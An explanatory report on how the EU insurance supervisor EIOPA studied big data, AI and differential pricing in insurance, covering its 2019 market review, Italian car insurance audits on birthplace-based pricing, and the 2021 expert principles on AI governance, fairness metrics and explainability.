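# EIOPA's work on big data, AI ethics and digitalisation in insurance

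## EIOPA, insurance pricing and the origins of the work

The European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA), based in Frankfurt, is the European Union body that coordinates the national supervisors of insurers and pension funds. In 2018 it began to study how insurers use big data and artificial intelligence (AI). It spent the next seven years reviewing markets, consulting outside experts and surveying firms before it issued a formal Opinion on AI governance in August 2025. Much of the work concerns pricing, where data about a customer most directly changes what the customer pays. In this report, an insurer is a company that carries insurance risk, and an intermediary is a broker, agent or other firm that sells insurance without carrying the risk.

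### What EIOPA can and cannot do

Each country's national supervisor, not EIOPA, supervises insurers from day to day and enforces the rules against firms that break them. EIOPA's main task, under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) No 1094/2010* (2010), is to get these supervisors to apply EU law in the same way. To do this, it drafts technical standards, issues guidelines and recommendations, and gives opinions. According to an overview of its instruments, EIOPA addresses an opinion to national supervisors when they interpret the rules differently, and a supervisory statement when the rules are already concrete and the differences lie mainly in how supervisors apply them.

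The regulation also gives EIOPA a few stronger powers. It can issue a warning when a financial activity seriously threatens EIOPA's objectives. It can temporarily ban or restrict a product that could cause customers significant financial damage, but only in cases specified by EU legislation or in an emergency, and it must review any ban at least every six months. In narrow circumstances it can address a decision to a single insurer. None of the documents described below relies on these powers.

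EIOPA issues supervisory statements, and opinions addressed to national supervisors, under Article 29 of the regulation, which gives it the task of building a common supervisory culture. Its market reviews and surveys rest on Article 8(1)(f), which obliges it to monitor and assess market developments, including trends in "innovative financial services". That wording dates from an amendment of December 2019, after EIOPA had published its first study of big data. The duty itself is older, since a European Parliament summary from the drafting of the original law lists the monitoring of new financial activities among the authority's tasks. EIOPA's *Report on the Digitalisation of the European Insurance Sector* (2024) cites Article 8(1)(f) as the authority's mandate and lists the tools it uses to fulfil it, including annual reports on consumer trends, thematic reviews of particular markets and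 roundtables with the industry.

### How an insurer builds a premium

Insurance works by pooling risks. A driver cannot know whether they will have an expensive accident next year, but an insurer with thousands of similar drivers can predict fairly well how many will claim.

In a hypothetical pool, each driver has a 5% chance of making a claim in a given year, and the average claim costs €6,000. The expected cost is therefore 0.05 × €6,000 = €300 per driver. With 100 drivers, the insurer expects five claims a year, and the standard deviation (the typical distance from that average) is about two claims, or more than 40% of the expected number. With 10,000 drivers, it expects 500 claims, and the standard deviation is about 22, or 4%. By the law of large numbers, a larger pool makes the cost per driver more predictable, as long as the accidents are independent of one another.

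Drivers who do not claim therefore pay for those who do. Private insurers do not normally share costs beyond that. EIOPA's *Artificial Intelligence Governance Principles* (2021), written by outside experts, explains that a private insurer charges more for a high risk and less for a low one, whereas a social insurance scheme may divide the total cost equally per head or in proportion to income. Private insurers tell high risks from low ones by using rating factors, which are characteristics of the customer or the insured object that change the premium, such as age or type of car.

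EIOPA's *Industry survey* (2018), the questionnaire that opened its first review, distinguishes a technical price from a street price. The technical price covers expected claims, commissions, expenses, the cost of capital and a profit margin. The street price is what the customer pays. The two can differ because of price optimisation, in which the insurer adjusts the premium for reasons other than risk and cost, such as how likely the customer is to shop around.

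In the invented pool, the €300 of expected claims plus €100 for costs and €20 for profit gives a technical price of €420. Anna and Ben have the same expected claims, cost the insurer the same to serve and buy the same cover, and both pay €420 in the first year. Before renewal, the insurer runs a model that predicts how each would react to a €40 increase, which would raise its profit per policy from €20 to €60.

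- Anna compares prices every year. The model predicts that the increase would cut the chance of her renewing from 90% to 25%. The insurer's expected profit on her policy would fall from €18 to €15, so it leaves her price alone.
- Ben has never asked another insurer for a quote. The model predicts that the chance of his renewing would fall only from 98% to 95%. The expected profit would rise from just under €20 to €57, so the insurer raises his price to €460.

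If the insurer does the same at the next two renewals, Ben pays €540 in the fourth year and Anna still pays €420. Over the three renewals, he has paid €240 more than Anna, and neither his driving nor the cost of serving him explains the difference.

Supervisors call this repeated increase "price walking". In its *Supervisory statement on differential pricing practices in non-life insurance lines of business* (2023), EIOPA replaced the term "price optimisation" with "differential pricing practices", on the ground that optimising a process is usually a good thing. The new definition is also clearer than the one in the 2018 glossary, which put commissions in the technical price but also counted discretionary commissions as price optimisation. Its test is whether customers with a similar risk and cost of service pay different premiums for the same product.

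Some customers gain from the practice, because insurers offer discounts to keep people like Anna. Agents and brokers had some freedom to do this long before machine learning. EIOPA's concern was that elderly people and those with little access to digital tools could end up in Ben's position. The 2021 expert report cites research by the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, which found that one in three consumers who paid high premiums showed at least one characteristic of vulnerability. That figure means little without the equivalent share among consumers who paid low premiums. The same research also found that people on lower incomes paid more for household insurance than those on higher incomes. This is stronger evidence, although differences in risk could explain part of the gap.

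Finer data can also change premiums without price optimisation, by improving the estimate of risk. Suppose the 5% chance of a claim in the invented pool is an average of two groups that the insurer could not previously tell apart. Nine drivers in ten have a 4% chance, and one in ten has a 14% chance. The insurer can now separate them using a new source of data, such as a sensor in the car.

| Invented pool of 10,000 drivers | Expected claims | Technical price before | Technical price after |
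|---|---|---|---|
| 9,000 lower-risk drivers | €240 | €420 | €360 |
| 1,000 higher-risk drivers | €840 | €420 | €960 |

The insurer collects the same total as before. Most drivers save €60 a year, and a minority pay €540 more, which some of them will be unable to afford. An individual insurer also cannot easily decline to use the new data. If it keeps charging everyone €420 while a competitor offers the lower-risk drivers €360, those drivers leave, leaving the insurer with customers who each pay €420 and cost it €940 in expected claims and expenses.

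Some people whom insurers used to treat as high risks can also use data to show that they are not, or to reduce their risk. EIOPA's expert group gave the examples of young drivers with sensors in their cars and people with type 2 diabetes who wear health trackers, who reportedly get cheaper cover as a result. People can do little about some other risks. The group mentioned homes in flood-prone areas and cited an Australian competition inquiry, which found that pricing by individual address had been a key contributor to rising household premiums.

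### The laws that already applied

When EIOPA began this work, three pieces of EU legislation and one court ruling already constrained, or would soon constrain, how insurers could use data.

- Solvency II, the directive on the governance and financial soundness of insurers, requires each insurer to have an effective system of governance, including risk management, that provides for sound and prudent management.
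- The Insurance Distribution Directive requires anyone who sells insurance to act honestly, fairly and professionally in the customer's best interests.
- The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a firm to have a lawful ground, such as consent or the performance of a contract, for using personal data, and to keep to purposes compatible with the one for which it collected them.
- The Test-Achats ruling, which the Court of Justice of the European Union gave in March 2011, requires insurers to charge men and women the same premium for the same risk in new contracts from 21 December 2012.

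The last of these does not stop insurers from using factors that correlate with sex, provided they are "true risk factors in their own right", as the European Commission explained in its *Guidelines on the application of Council Directive 2004/113/EC to insurance* (2011). An insurer may charge more for a powerful engine, even though men drive more powerful cars on average, but it may not set motor premiums by the driver's height or weight, which would mostly stand in for sex. This distinction is fairly easy to make for a single factor but much harder for a model that combines many variables in non-linear ways. EIOPA warned in 2023 that such combinations raise the risk of unlawful discrimination.

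The Insurance Distribution Directive applies directly to Ben's case, but EIOPA did not explain how until 2023. The directive has no rule about renewal prices, but it contains the general duty of fairness and requires firms that design insurance products to check that each product suits its intended customers. EIOPA reasoned that price is a characteristic of the product, and that repeatedly raising a customer's premium because he is unlikely to shop around cannot suit any group of customers. It concluded that the practice breaches the directive. This conclusion covers repeated increases, not every difference in price between similar customers. EIOPA also said that it did not mean to interfere directly in insurers' pricing decisions.

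### How the work began

EIOPA began its work on big data jointly with the EU's two other financial supervisory authorities, the European Banking Authority and the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA). In December 2016 the three, known together as the European Supervisory Authorities, published a discussion paper on the use of big data by financial institutions. They received 68 responses and in March 2018 published their conclusions in the *Joint Committee Final Report on Big Data*.

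Many of the firms that responded expected better products, less fraud and more accurate pricing. Consumer organisations and some professional associations warned that finer segmentation could leave higher-risk people without affordable cover. Some respondents singled out price optimisation as a way to exploit customers who lack the time or financial skills to compare offers. Most respondents nevertheless thought the existing rules were enough.

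The authorities broadly sided with the majority. In a press release, ESMA's *ESAs weigh benefits and risks of Big Data* (2018), they judged that the benefits currently outweighed the risks and that existing law already mitigated many of those risks. They considered new legislation premature because the GDPR would not apply until May 2018 and the Insurance Distribution Directive was not yet fully in force either. Instead, they listed good practices that firms could adopt voluntarily, such as checking their big data tools periodically, taking care with data from social media and balancing automated decisions with human intervention.

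This position was reasonable, but the evidence behind it was thin. The European Supervisory Authorities had collected opinions from interested parties across banking, insurance and securities, but had not measured what firms were doing. Their statement that there was "limited evidence" of harm from finer segmentation could mean that little harm had occurred or that nobody had yet looked for it systematically. Each authority undertook to consider whether to monitor more closely how firms in its sector set prices and choose rating factors.

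On 6 July 2018, less than four months after the joint report, EIOPA (2018) announced an EU-wide review of motor and health insurance to gather "empirical evidence" on how insurers and intermediaries used big data, from product design and pricing to claims. The questionnaire defined big data analytics broadly because firms did not agree on where data analysis ended and machine learning or AI began. EIOPA published the results in May 2019, according to *EIOPA thematic review*, a briefing note for the consultancy Milliman (McIlvanna, Phelan and O'Baoighill, 2019).

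The table lists the main documents in order. None of them binds insurers. The 2023 statement and the 2025 Opinion come closest to having legal effect, because they set out how EIOPA expects national supervisors to apply laws that do bind insurers.

| Date | Document | Author | Legal weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2018 | Joint report on big data | European Supervisory Authorities | None; suggests voluntary good practices |
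| May 2019 | Review of big data analytics in motor and health insurance | EIOPA | None; a market study |
| June 2021 | AI governance principles | Expert group convened by EIOPA | None; not necessarily EIOPA's own position |
| February 2023 | Supervisory statement on differential pricing | EIOPA | Non-binding; addressed to national supervisors |
| April 2024 | Report on digitalisation, from a 2023 survey | EIOPA | None; a market study |
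| 2025 | Survey on generative AI | EIOPA | None; a market study |
| August 2025 | Opinion on AI governance | EIOPA | Non-binding; addressed to national supervisors |

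## The 2019 review of big data in motor and health insurance

After a joint report based on opinions, EIOPA asked firms directly what data they held, how they used it and how it affected their prices. EIOPA uses such thematic reviews partly as an "early warning" that a problem in some national markets could appear in others.

### How EIOPA collected the evidence

EIOPA received answers to its 2018 questionnaire from 222 insurers and intermediaries in 28 jurisdictions. The insurers accounted for about 60% of gross written premiums (the total premiums on policies sold in a period) for motor and health insurance in their national markets, according to EIOPA's fact sheet on the results, *Big Data Analytics in Motor and Health Insurance* (2019). They included established firms and start-ups. EIOPA also took evidence from national supervisors and two consumer associations.

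The questionnaire had 33 questions. It covered firms' data and analytical tools, then each stage of the business from product design to claims, with a separate part on pricing and underwriting (deciding whom to cover and on what terms). The last questions were about the benefits and difficulties firms saw and how they guarded against errors and discrimination. Firms had to tick which of 15 characteristics affected their prices. The list included shopping habits, comments on social media and having been a victim of domestic violence. EIOPA also asked whether firms set claim settlement offers by predicting whether the customer would accept them.

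Sixty per cent is good coverage, but most of the published percentages are shares of firms, so a start-up with a few thousand customers counts as much as a market leader. The answers are also self-reported, and firms gave them to a body that works with their supervisors.

### New data and new tools

Firms were using new data alongside their traditional sources. Fifty of the 222 already used data from connected devices, such as sensors in cars and fitness trackers. According to McIlvanna and colleagues, some motor insurers supplemented postcodes with exact coordinates, which let them assess risks such as crime house by house. Firms were also making more use of outside data. They used bank and credit card records to check for fraud and to predict which customers would shop around, and many paid third parties to track social media for signs of fraudulent claims. Some bought ready-made credit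 scores or driving scores, along with the algorithms behind them.

Nine firms from seven countries, only 4% of the participants, planned to use genetic data within three years. Genetic data raises harder questions than car sensor data does. McIlvanna and colleagues asked whether an insurer that finds a predisposition to disease in an applicant's DNA would have to tell the applicant.

EIOPA reported that 31% of firms were actively using AI or machine learning (software that builds a model from data) and another 24% were testing it. The chart in the fact sheet shows that 28% had no plans and 17% left the question blank. Active users were therefore about 37% of the firms that answered (31 ÷ 83). Across all 222 firms, the share could be anywhere from 31%, if none of the firms that left the question blank used these tools, to 48%, if all of them did. The lower end seems more likely, because the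 questionnaire asked firms to describe their tools in their own words, and a firm without any would have had little to write.

A third of firms (33%) used cloud computing services, and a further 32% expected to do so within three years. Most firms used big data analytics in handling claims, most often to detect fraud. A typical fraud model scores each claim, and investigators concentrate on the highest-scoring ones. Other tools estimated repair costs from photographs or checked invoices automatically.

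Only 15% of motor insurers and 4% of health insurers sold usage-based insurance, whose price or services depend on data from a device. Motor devices recorded data such as speed, braking, cornering and the time of day, and health devices recorded heart rate, steps and sleep. Insurers used the data to offer discounts and services, such as an automatic emergency call after a crash in some motor policies and help with managing diabetes in some health policies.

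### Pricing

Most firms said that they had not increased the number of risk pools (groups of customers whom they treat as equally risky) they used in motor insurance in the previous three years, although a significant minority had. Almost half expected to increase the number of rating factors they used by up to 25% within three years. One firm already used more than 350 factors.

Few firms calculated a separate price for every policy. Some thought this impossible without data on how each customer drives, some thought it undesirable, and several cited the GDPR as an obstacle. EIOPA found that most rating factors had a causal link to risk. Firms used others as proxies for another risk factor or for the customer's wealth or price sensitivity. Using a proxy for price sensitivity is a form of price optimisation.

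Only six firms, under 3% of participants, reported using price optimisation at renewal. This probably understates how common the practice was, as firms had an obvious reason not to disclose it. EIOPA surveyed national supervisors for its 2021 consumer trends report, and 59% of them saw evidence of price optimisation in their motor markets, according to the trade publication Intelligent Insurer. That survey is more recent and measures something different, since a supervisor could answer yes after finding a single firm doing it. Even so, most supervisors could hardly have noticed a practice confined to six firms across 28 jurisdictions.

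### Testing whether finer pricing shuts people out

Consumer organisations had warned that higher-risk people could lose access to affordable cover. EIOPA looked for signs of this in three kinds of data.

- **Spread of premiums.** Firms gave the average and standard deviation of their premiums for 2016, 2017 and the middle of 2018, for both the technical price and the street price. If insurers were separating good risks from bad ones more sharply, the standard deviation should have risen.
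- **Rejections.** Firms estimated how the number of applicants they turned away had changed over three years and how it would change over the next three.
- **Insurability schemes.** These provide affordable cover to high-risk people whom insurers have rejected or quoted very high prices. Growing membership would suggest that the ordinary market was excluding more of them.

None of the three had changed much, and EIOPA concluded that there was no evidence "as yet" of exclusion. Some firms instead expected better estimates of risk to draw more competitors into the high-risk market.

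The result is plausible for 2018, when most firms were not yet using AI and few sold usage-based policies. The data would also have missed much of any exclusion that occurred. In the invented pool described earlier, finer data replaces a single premium of €420 with €360 for 9,000 drivers and €960 for the other 1,000. The standard deviation of premiums rises from zero to €180, which EIOPA would notice. If the 1,000 then drop their cover because they cannot afford it, everyone left pays €360 and the standard deviation returns to zero. The insurer has not rejected anyone, so the lost customers would appear in EIOPA's data only if their country had an insurability scheme and they joined it.

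An average can also hide large changes for a small group. Premiums in a pool already differ by age, car and address, perhaps with a standard deviation of €300. If new data adds €540 to the premiums of 1% of customers, regardless of what they paid before, and takes about €5 off everyone else's, the standard deviation rises only to about €305. The question on rejections was even less precise, because firms answered in bands 25 percentage points wide, so a firm that rejected 2% more applicants gave the same answer as one that rejected 24% more.

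EIOPA told firms in the questionnaire that a trend in premiums could have many causes and that it would interpret the figures cautiously, alongside other information.

### What audits of Italian car insurance found

Researchers can also test prices from the outside by requesting quotes as customers. Fabris, Mishler and colleagues did this on a popular comparison website in July 2020 for *Algorithmic Audit of Italian Car Insurance* (2021). Their study is useful here because Italian law requires insurers to offer compulsory motor cover to every driver. An insurer that does not want a customer has to discourage them without refusing cover, and a count of rejections may not capture this.

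The researchers invented 2,160 drivers by combining different values for sex, birthplace, age, city of residence, car, annual mileage and claims history. The site returned 19,608 quotes from nine companies. Drivers who differed only in sex or birthplace formed blocks of 12. The researchers requested the quotes in each block one after another, in random order, so that a general change in prices would not distort the comparison. They also repeated some queries unchanged to measure how much quotes varied by chance.

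Their standard was "fairness through unawareness". If *s* is a protected characteristic and *x* is everything else about the driver, a pricing function *f* meets the standard when *f*(*s*, *x*) = *f*(*s′*, *x*) for any two values of *s*. The price must stay the same if only the driver's sex or birthplace changes. This is close to what the rules require. EU law forbids insurers to use sex directly, and in 2014 the Italian supervisor asked them, in non-binding guidance, to stop using country of birth.

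Rondina, Vetrò and colleagues repeated the exercise in January 2024 with 7,680 queries, which returned quotes from six companies (*Testing software for non-discrimination*, 2025). The table gives the median price difference between otherwise identical drivers, based on the average of each driver's five cheapest quotes.

| Drivers compared | Fabris and colleagues, July 2020 | Rondina and colleagues, January 2024 |
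|---|---|---|
| Born in Rome rather than Milan | +€7 | +€2 |
| Born in Naples rather than Milan | +€53 | +€113 |
| Born in Romania rather than Milan | +€39 | Not tested |
| Born in Ghana rather than Milan | +€84 | Not tested |
| Born in Laos rather than Milan | +€78 | Not tested |
| Born in Morocco rather than Milan | Not tested | +€252 |
| Born in China rather than Milan | Not tested | +€128 |
| Woman rather than man | €0 | €0 |

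Chance does not explain the differences by birthplace. In 2020, 89% of repeated identical queries gave prices within €5 of each other, compared with fewer than 10% of pairs of queries that differed in birthplace. In extreme cases, a driver born in Laos paid €1,000 more than one born in Milan. Only 69 Laotian citizens lived in Italy at the time, so it is hard to see how an insurer could have worked out their risk from claims data. Four of the nine companies did not appear to use sex or birthplace, which suggests an insurer can do business without them.

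Sex did affect individual quotes, even though its median effect was zero. Only 39% of the pairs that differed in sex were within €5 of each other in 2020. Some of the differences favoured women and others favoured men, so they cancelled out in the median. A survey that collects averages would also miss effects that cancel out.

Drivers with riskier profiles also saw fewer quotes. The site showed 18-year-olds an average of 7.1 quotes and 32-year-olds 9.8. In 26% of the matched pairs, the company with the cheapest quote for the older driver gave the younger one no quote. Rondina and colleagues found a less consistent pattern in 2024, when some companies appeared only for drivers with the worst claims records.

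Both audits used a single comparison website and fictional driver profiles that do not represent Italian drivers as a whole. Fabris and colleagues also checked one company's own website and found the same patterns there. The second study covered different companies and left out 18-year-olds, so its higher figure for Naples in 2024 does not show that discrimination grew.

Neither study shows that big data or AI caused the differences. Insurers ask for birthplace on ordinary forms, and Italian insurers were using nationality-related factors before 2010. The audits therefore do not contradict EIOPA's finding about big data analytics, but they do cast doubt on its method. Many firms had told EIOPA that their practices were ethical because they complied with the law, and checking that claim takes evidence such as a few thousand quotes, which a questionnaire does not provide.

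### Bias and opaque models

EIOPA was more worried about the models than about exclusion. It noted that they often rely on correlations without establishing causes, and that machine learning will reinforce any bias in past data unless a firm has adequate safeguards. For example, if an insurer's investigators had always checked claims from one district most closely, its records would contain more proven fraud from that district, and a model trained on them would direct the investigators back there.

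A second concern was that firms cannot meaningfully explain some results of "black box" models, such as neural networks, which pass data through many layers of calculation. This makes bias harder to find. It also leaves a customer who receives a high quote with no useful reason for it and no obvious way to challenge it.

Most insurers said they had not had problems with accuracy and had robust governance to deal with any that arose. Many said they did not use black boxes. Those that did either bought them from outside or used them to support human decisions. Several firms capped the output of their machine learning models to prevent extreme results, and many used third-party data only for marketing because its quality was uneven. Some, however, admitted they were unsure how to explain the results to customers. Capping is a sensible precaution against very high prices, but it does not stop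 a model from overcharging a whole group by a moderate amount.

### The industry's reading and EIOPA's follow-up

Insurance Europe, which represents the industry, welcomed the report within days. *Insurance Europe endorses EU verdict on benefits of big data* (Sheehan, 2019) reports the group's view that EIOPA had confirmed there was no evidence of exclusion and had acknowledged the many EU rules already in place. The group concluded that there was "currently no need for further regulatory measures".

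The first half of this is a fair account of the report, though it omits the words "as yet". The conclusion is Insurance Europe's own. EIOPA saw many opportunities in big data analytics and judged that firms generally had sound data governance or were developing it. But it expected the effects to grow, and wrote that there were risks that "need to be further addressed in practice", particularly over fairness and the explainability of AI. According to McIlvanna and colleagues, EIOPA planned to consider governance rules specific to big data analytics. It had neither called for new legislation nor ruled it out.

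EIOPA and Insurance Europe came to disagree more about pricing. EIOPA's *Impact Assessment of Supervisory statement on differential pricing practices in non-life insurance* (2022) found that leaving things as they were would not protect consumers adequately. Insurance Europe replied that there was no evidence that using AI to set premiums was damaging, according to a summary by the law firm Arthur Cox.

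In 2019 EIOPA promised to do further work on fairness and the explainability of AI, issue guidelines on cloud computing, and look at the firms that sell data and scores to insurers. The fairness work led to the expert group that wrote the 2021 principles. Pension Policy International's *Publication of EIOPA's Annual Report 2019* traces the group directly to the review.

EIOPA also delivered the cloud guidelines in early 2020, and they applied from January 2021. The review had less influence on them. The European Commission had asked the three supervisory authorities in March 2018 to explore the need for such guidelines, and EIOPA had already published a report on the subject in March 2019, as Hogan Lovells' *EIOPA to produce cloud outsourcing guidelines for insurers* explains. The review's contribution was a measure of how many firms the guidelines would affect.

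EIOPA's 2023 supervisory statement on differential pricing also builds on the review. While preparing it, EIOPA considered banning differential pricing altogether, but decided against this partly because some customers benefit from the practice, and partly because there was arguably not enough EU-level evidence about its use and its effects on consumers. EIOPA also considered a second thematic review to collect that evidence, but rejected it because it would have delayed any action by at least one to two years.

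## The 2021 principles for governing AI

The 2019 review raised questions about fairness that supervisors could not settle alone, such as which personal data an insurer may reasonably use to set a price. In September 2019 EIOPA set up the Consultative Expert Group on Digital Ethics in insurance to examine them. The group worked until June 2021, according to BETTER FINANCE (2021), a member organisation that represents investors and users of financial services. The group produced six principles for governing AI, with guidance on applying each.

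### The group and its starting point

EIOPA's expert group had 40 members. Thirteen worked for insurers or pension companies, seven for universities, and five for organisations concerned with consumers or financial inclusion. Two of the three chairs, Esko Kivisaari and Lutz Wilhelmy, came from the Actuarial Association of Europe, and the third, Pedro Écija Serrano, came from the accounting firm Grant Thornton. The framework presents the group's views, not necessarily EIOPA's. The members supported it as a whole but not every sentence in it, and the text records several disagreements.

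The group started from the *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, which a European Commission expert group published in April 2019. Those guidelines set seven requirements for AI in any sector. The insurance group turned five of them into principles: fairness and non-discrimination, transparency and explainability, human oversight, data governance and record keeping, and robustness and performance. It covered accountability and social effects under these headings and left out the environment.

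Its main addition was a sixth principle, proportionality, under which a firm sets its controls on each use of AI according to the harm that use could do. Solvency II already requires insurers to match their governance to the nature, scale and complexity of their business. Proportionality suits AI in insurance because the uses range from sorting emails to deciding who can afford health cover. The group also defined AI broadly enough to include statistical methods, so the principles apply to conventional pricing models as well as neural networks.

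### How the impact assessment works

A firm applies proportionality through an impact assessment, which grades a use case by how severe the harm could be and how likely it is. Ten indicators measure severity (six for customers and four for the firm) and seven measure likelihood. An annex describes what counts as low, medium or high on each indicator, although it leaves the medium grade for model complexity blank. The group drew on assessments that firms already make, mainly those required by the GDPR and Solvency II.

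Take an invented health insurer with two use cases. In one, a simple program copies changes of address from online forms into customer records. EIOPA's expert group itself gave simple back-office automation as an example of low impact. In the other, a complex model sets premiums automatically, using medical histories and data that an outside company collects from fitness trackers with customers' consent. The annex's descriptions lead to roughly these grades:

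| Indicator | Copying addresses | Pricing health insurance |
|---|---|---|
| **Severity for customers** | | |
| Number affected | Low | High |
| Contact with customers and effect on their interests | Low | High |
| Effect on vulnerable customers | Medium | High |
| Influence on customers' behaviour | Low | Medium |
| Discrimination | Low | High |
| Importance of the type of insurance | High | High |
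| **Severity for the firm** | | |
| Business continuity | Low | High |
| Financial impact | Low | High |
| Legal impact | Low | High |
| Reputational impact | Low | High |
| **Likelihood** | | |
| Scoring or profiling | Low | High |
| Automated decisions | Low | High |
| Systematic monitoring | Low | Medium |
| Model complexity | Low | High |
| Novelty | Low | Medium |
| Type and amount of data | Medium | High |
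| Outside data or software | Low | Medium |

The firm then settles on one level for severity and one for likelihood, and reads the risk from a grid:

| | Low severity | Medium severity | High severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| **High likelihood** | Medium risk | High risk | High risk |
| **Medium likelihood** | Low risk | Medium risk | High risk |
| **Low likelihood** | Low risk | Low risk | Medium risk |

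Fourteen of the 17 grades for the address program are low, so most firms would call it low risk. The pricing model has 13 high grades and no low ones, which makes it high risk.

The group gave no formula for combining the 17 grades into two levels. Each firm chooses how much weight to give each indicator, and may decide that a single indicator is enough to make a use case high risk. The program that copies addresses has one high grade, because health insurance is an essential product. If the insurer bases severity on that grade alone, the program is medium risk on the grid.

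Judgement can also lower the pricing model's risk rating. Suppose the insurer sells only supplementary dental cover to a few thousand people in a country with a strong public health service. It could grade both the number of people affected and the importance of the product as medium. If it gives these indicators the most weight and also judges likelihood to be medium, the model is rated medium risk. The group would probably have objected, since it describes pricing and underwriting as high-impact without exception in its chapter on data.

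An AI system's impact level affects who must approve it. In the group's example of how a firm might divide responsibilities, a high-impact system needs approval from its developers, the board, the compliance function, the head of IT and the AI officer. For a medium-impact system, the board only receives information and compliance only advises. A low-impact system needs only its developers' approval.

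The firm then chooses safeguards under the other five principles and checks whether the combination is sufficient. The group set no threshold for this check. The initial assessment is meant to come before the safeguards, yet a complex model can receive a medium grade for discrimination instead of a high one partly because it already has human oversight and monitoring. A firm could therefore count the same safeguard twice, first to lower the initial risk and again to show that it has dealt with the remaining risk.

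### Fairness in rating factors

The longest chapter is about fairness, and its most practical advice is on rating factors. A factor should correlate with claims, and the insurer should be able to explain why. For example, being beside a river makes a house more likely to flood, but its owner's low credit score does not, even if people with low scores claim more often on average.

The group's members disagreed about what counts as a causal link, so they settled for a "valid explanation or rationale". This is a fairly weak test, because an insurer can find a plausible story for many correlations. The group's own discussion of credit scores includes one such story, that insolvent people may live less carefully.

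Members of EIOPA's expert group also disagreed about credit scores. They agreed that insurers should not set prices using scores built from shopping habits or phone use. For certain types of insurance, some members would have allowed scores based on hard facts such as insolvency, as long as vulnerable customers did not face disproportionately high prices. Others would have let insurers use these scores only to guard against non-payment, for example by asking for the premium in advance. Under either restriction, other customers must pay for any extra risk that the insurer cannot charge for.

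A factor can also stand in for a protected trait such as ethnic origin. In many postcodes, most people belong to one ethnic group. In motor insurance, a postcode also shows where a customer lives, which may not be where they drive. The expert group advised insurers to avoid large price differences between neighbouring areas.

Deleting the protected trait and its obvious proxies may not help much if a complex model can reconstruct the trait from other data. One remedy is to include the trait while building the model. For example, if men drive more powerful cars, a model built with data on each driver's sex can estimate the effect of engine power separately from the effect of sex.

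### Fairness metrics

Another remedy is to test the model's results for each group of customers. Suppose a fraud model checks 1,000 claims from each of two groups. In both groups, it flags 80% of the fraudulent claims and 10% of the honest ones.

| Invented fraud model | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent claims flagged | 80 of 100 | 40 of 50 |
| Honest claims flagged | 90 of 900 | 95 of 950 |
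| Share of all claims flagged | 17% | 13.5% |
| Share of flagged claims that are fraudulent | 47% | 30% |

The model meets a standard called equalised odds, because it is right and wrong equally often for both groups. It fails demographic parity, which requires it to flag both groups at the same rate. It also fails calibration, which the expert group defines as a flag being equally reliable for both groups. Of the people flagged, 70% in group B are honest, compared with 53% in group A. When the true fraud rates differ between groups, no useful model can meet all three standards.

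EIOPA's expert group therefore left the choice of metric to each firm. It thought metrics were worth considering for high-impact uses, but it considered the techniques for building them into a model too immature to recommend, and thought it was too early to use them in regulation. Insurers also lack some of the necessary data, because they do not normally record ethnicity or religion. Some insurers estimate these from census figures for each postcode. The estimates can reveal a pattern, but an insurer that used them to adjust prices would miss poor people who live in rich areas.

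### Pricing by willingness to pay

The members also disagreed about price optimisation. Some opposed the restrictions that regulators in the UK and some US states had proposed or introduced, arguing that insurers should be free to offer discounts to win or keep customers.

The compromise covers essential types of insurance. Insurers should not set prices by estimating the most a customer would pay, or by checking competitors' quotes for that customer in real time to find the highest price they can charge. They may still predict who is likely to leave and offer those customers a discount, provided they make reasonable efforts not to disadvantage vulnerable people disproportionately. They should raise renewal prices only because risks or costs have risen. The group applied the same reasoning to claims, saying insurers should not base settlement offers on how little a customer would accept.

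This would rule out Ben's price increases in the earlier example, while allowing a discount for Anna. But the group counted the end of an introductory discount as a legitimate reason for an increase. An insurer could set the full price at €460, give both customers €40 off in the first year, and renew the discount only for Anna. Ben would then pay €460 at his first renewal, as before. The advice would still prevent the later increases to €500 and €540.

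### Explanations, oversight and records

The group wanted explanations to suit the person receiving them. Customers should learn the main factors that affect their premium and, where possible, what they could change to lower it. Auditors and supervisors need much more, including the code, the training data and the model's known weaknesses.

For high-impact uses, EIOPA's expert group preferred models that people can understand, even if they were somewhat less accurate. A firm that uses a black-box model can add tools such as LIME and SHAP, which estimate how much each input contributed to a particular result. These tools can mislead because SHAP's sampling treats inputs as independent, which they often are not, and small changes in a LIME setting can produce a very different explanation.

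Human oversight matters most in fraud detection. A model may suggest which claims to investigate, but the group insisted that the model should never label a customer fraudulent without staff involvement. The insurer has to prove fraud, and an unjustified investigation is distressing for someone who has just had an accident. Customers also need this protection because the insurer cannot explain the model in detail without helping fraudsters.

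In pricing, by contrast, the group saw little benefit in employees changing individual premiums, because this could lead to different prices for similar risks. It wanted experts to design and test the model, set limits on its output and look for unexpected patterns in the results.

The remaining two principles are closer to ordinary good practice:

- **Data governance and records.** Data should be accurate, complete and appropriate, whether the firm collected it or bought it. For high-impact uses, the firm should record why it chose the model, how it prepared the data and how it measures performance. It should also keep the code and training data, so that someone can reconstruct a disputed decision. If this is too burdensome, it may find another way to make the model auditable.
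- **Robustness and performance.** The firm should choose measures of accuracy that fit the purpose and monitor them after launch. It should retest the model when conditions change, protect it from attack and have a fallback, such as a simpler set of rules.

### When one safeguard can replace another

A firm does not need to do equally well on every principle. For example, models that estimate repair costs from photographs are hard to explain, but they have no practical alternative. An insurer can compensate by checking its data carefully and having a person review claims above a certain value. Conversely, if people have little involvement in building and running a model, it should be easier to explain.

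Human review can substitute for an explanation of how a model works when the reviewer can catch the same errors. An engineer who looks at a damaged car can see that a model's estimate is wrong without knowing how the model produced it. But an investigator who receives only the claims flagged by a fraud model cannot tell that it flags too many honest people from one ethnic group. EIOPA's expert group recognised this problem and asked for sound training data and statistical tests in addition to human review.

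### Objections

Because firms set their own weights, two insurers could grade the same model differently, and each would have a commercial reason to choose the lower grade. The group responded that firms differ and should document their reasoning. This documentation helps supervisors who ask to see it, but it does not make grades comparable between insurers.

A related complaint is that the group never defined fairness. The group replied that the meaning depends on the context and the people involved, and that neither the GDPR nor the Insurance Distribution Directive defines it. It asked each firm to define its own approach and measure itself against that, which lets a firm choose a standard it already meets. The specific advice on credit scores and renewal prices is more useful, because an outsider can check whether a firm follows it.

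EIOPA (2021) called the principles "non-binding and illustrative" guidance when it published the report, though much of the guidance rests on laws that do bind firms. Lawyers still advised firms to pay attention, and CMS Law-Now's *Ethical artificial intelligence governance principles* (2021) treated the principles as a sign of where the rules for the market were heading.

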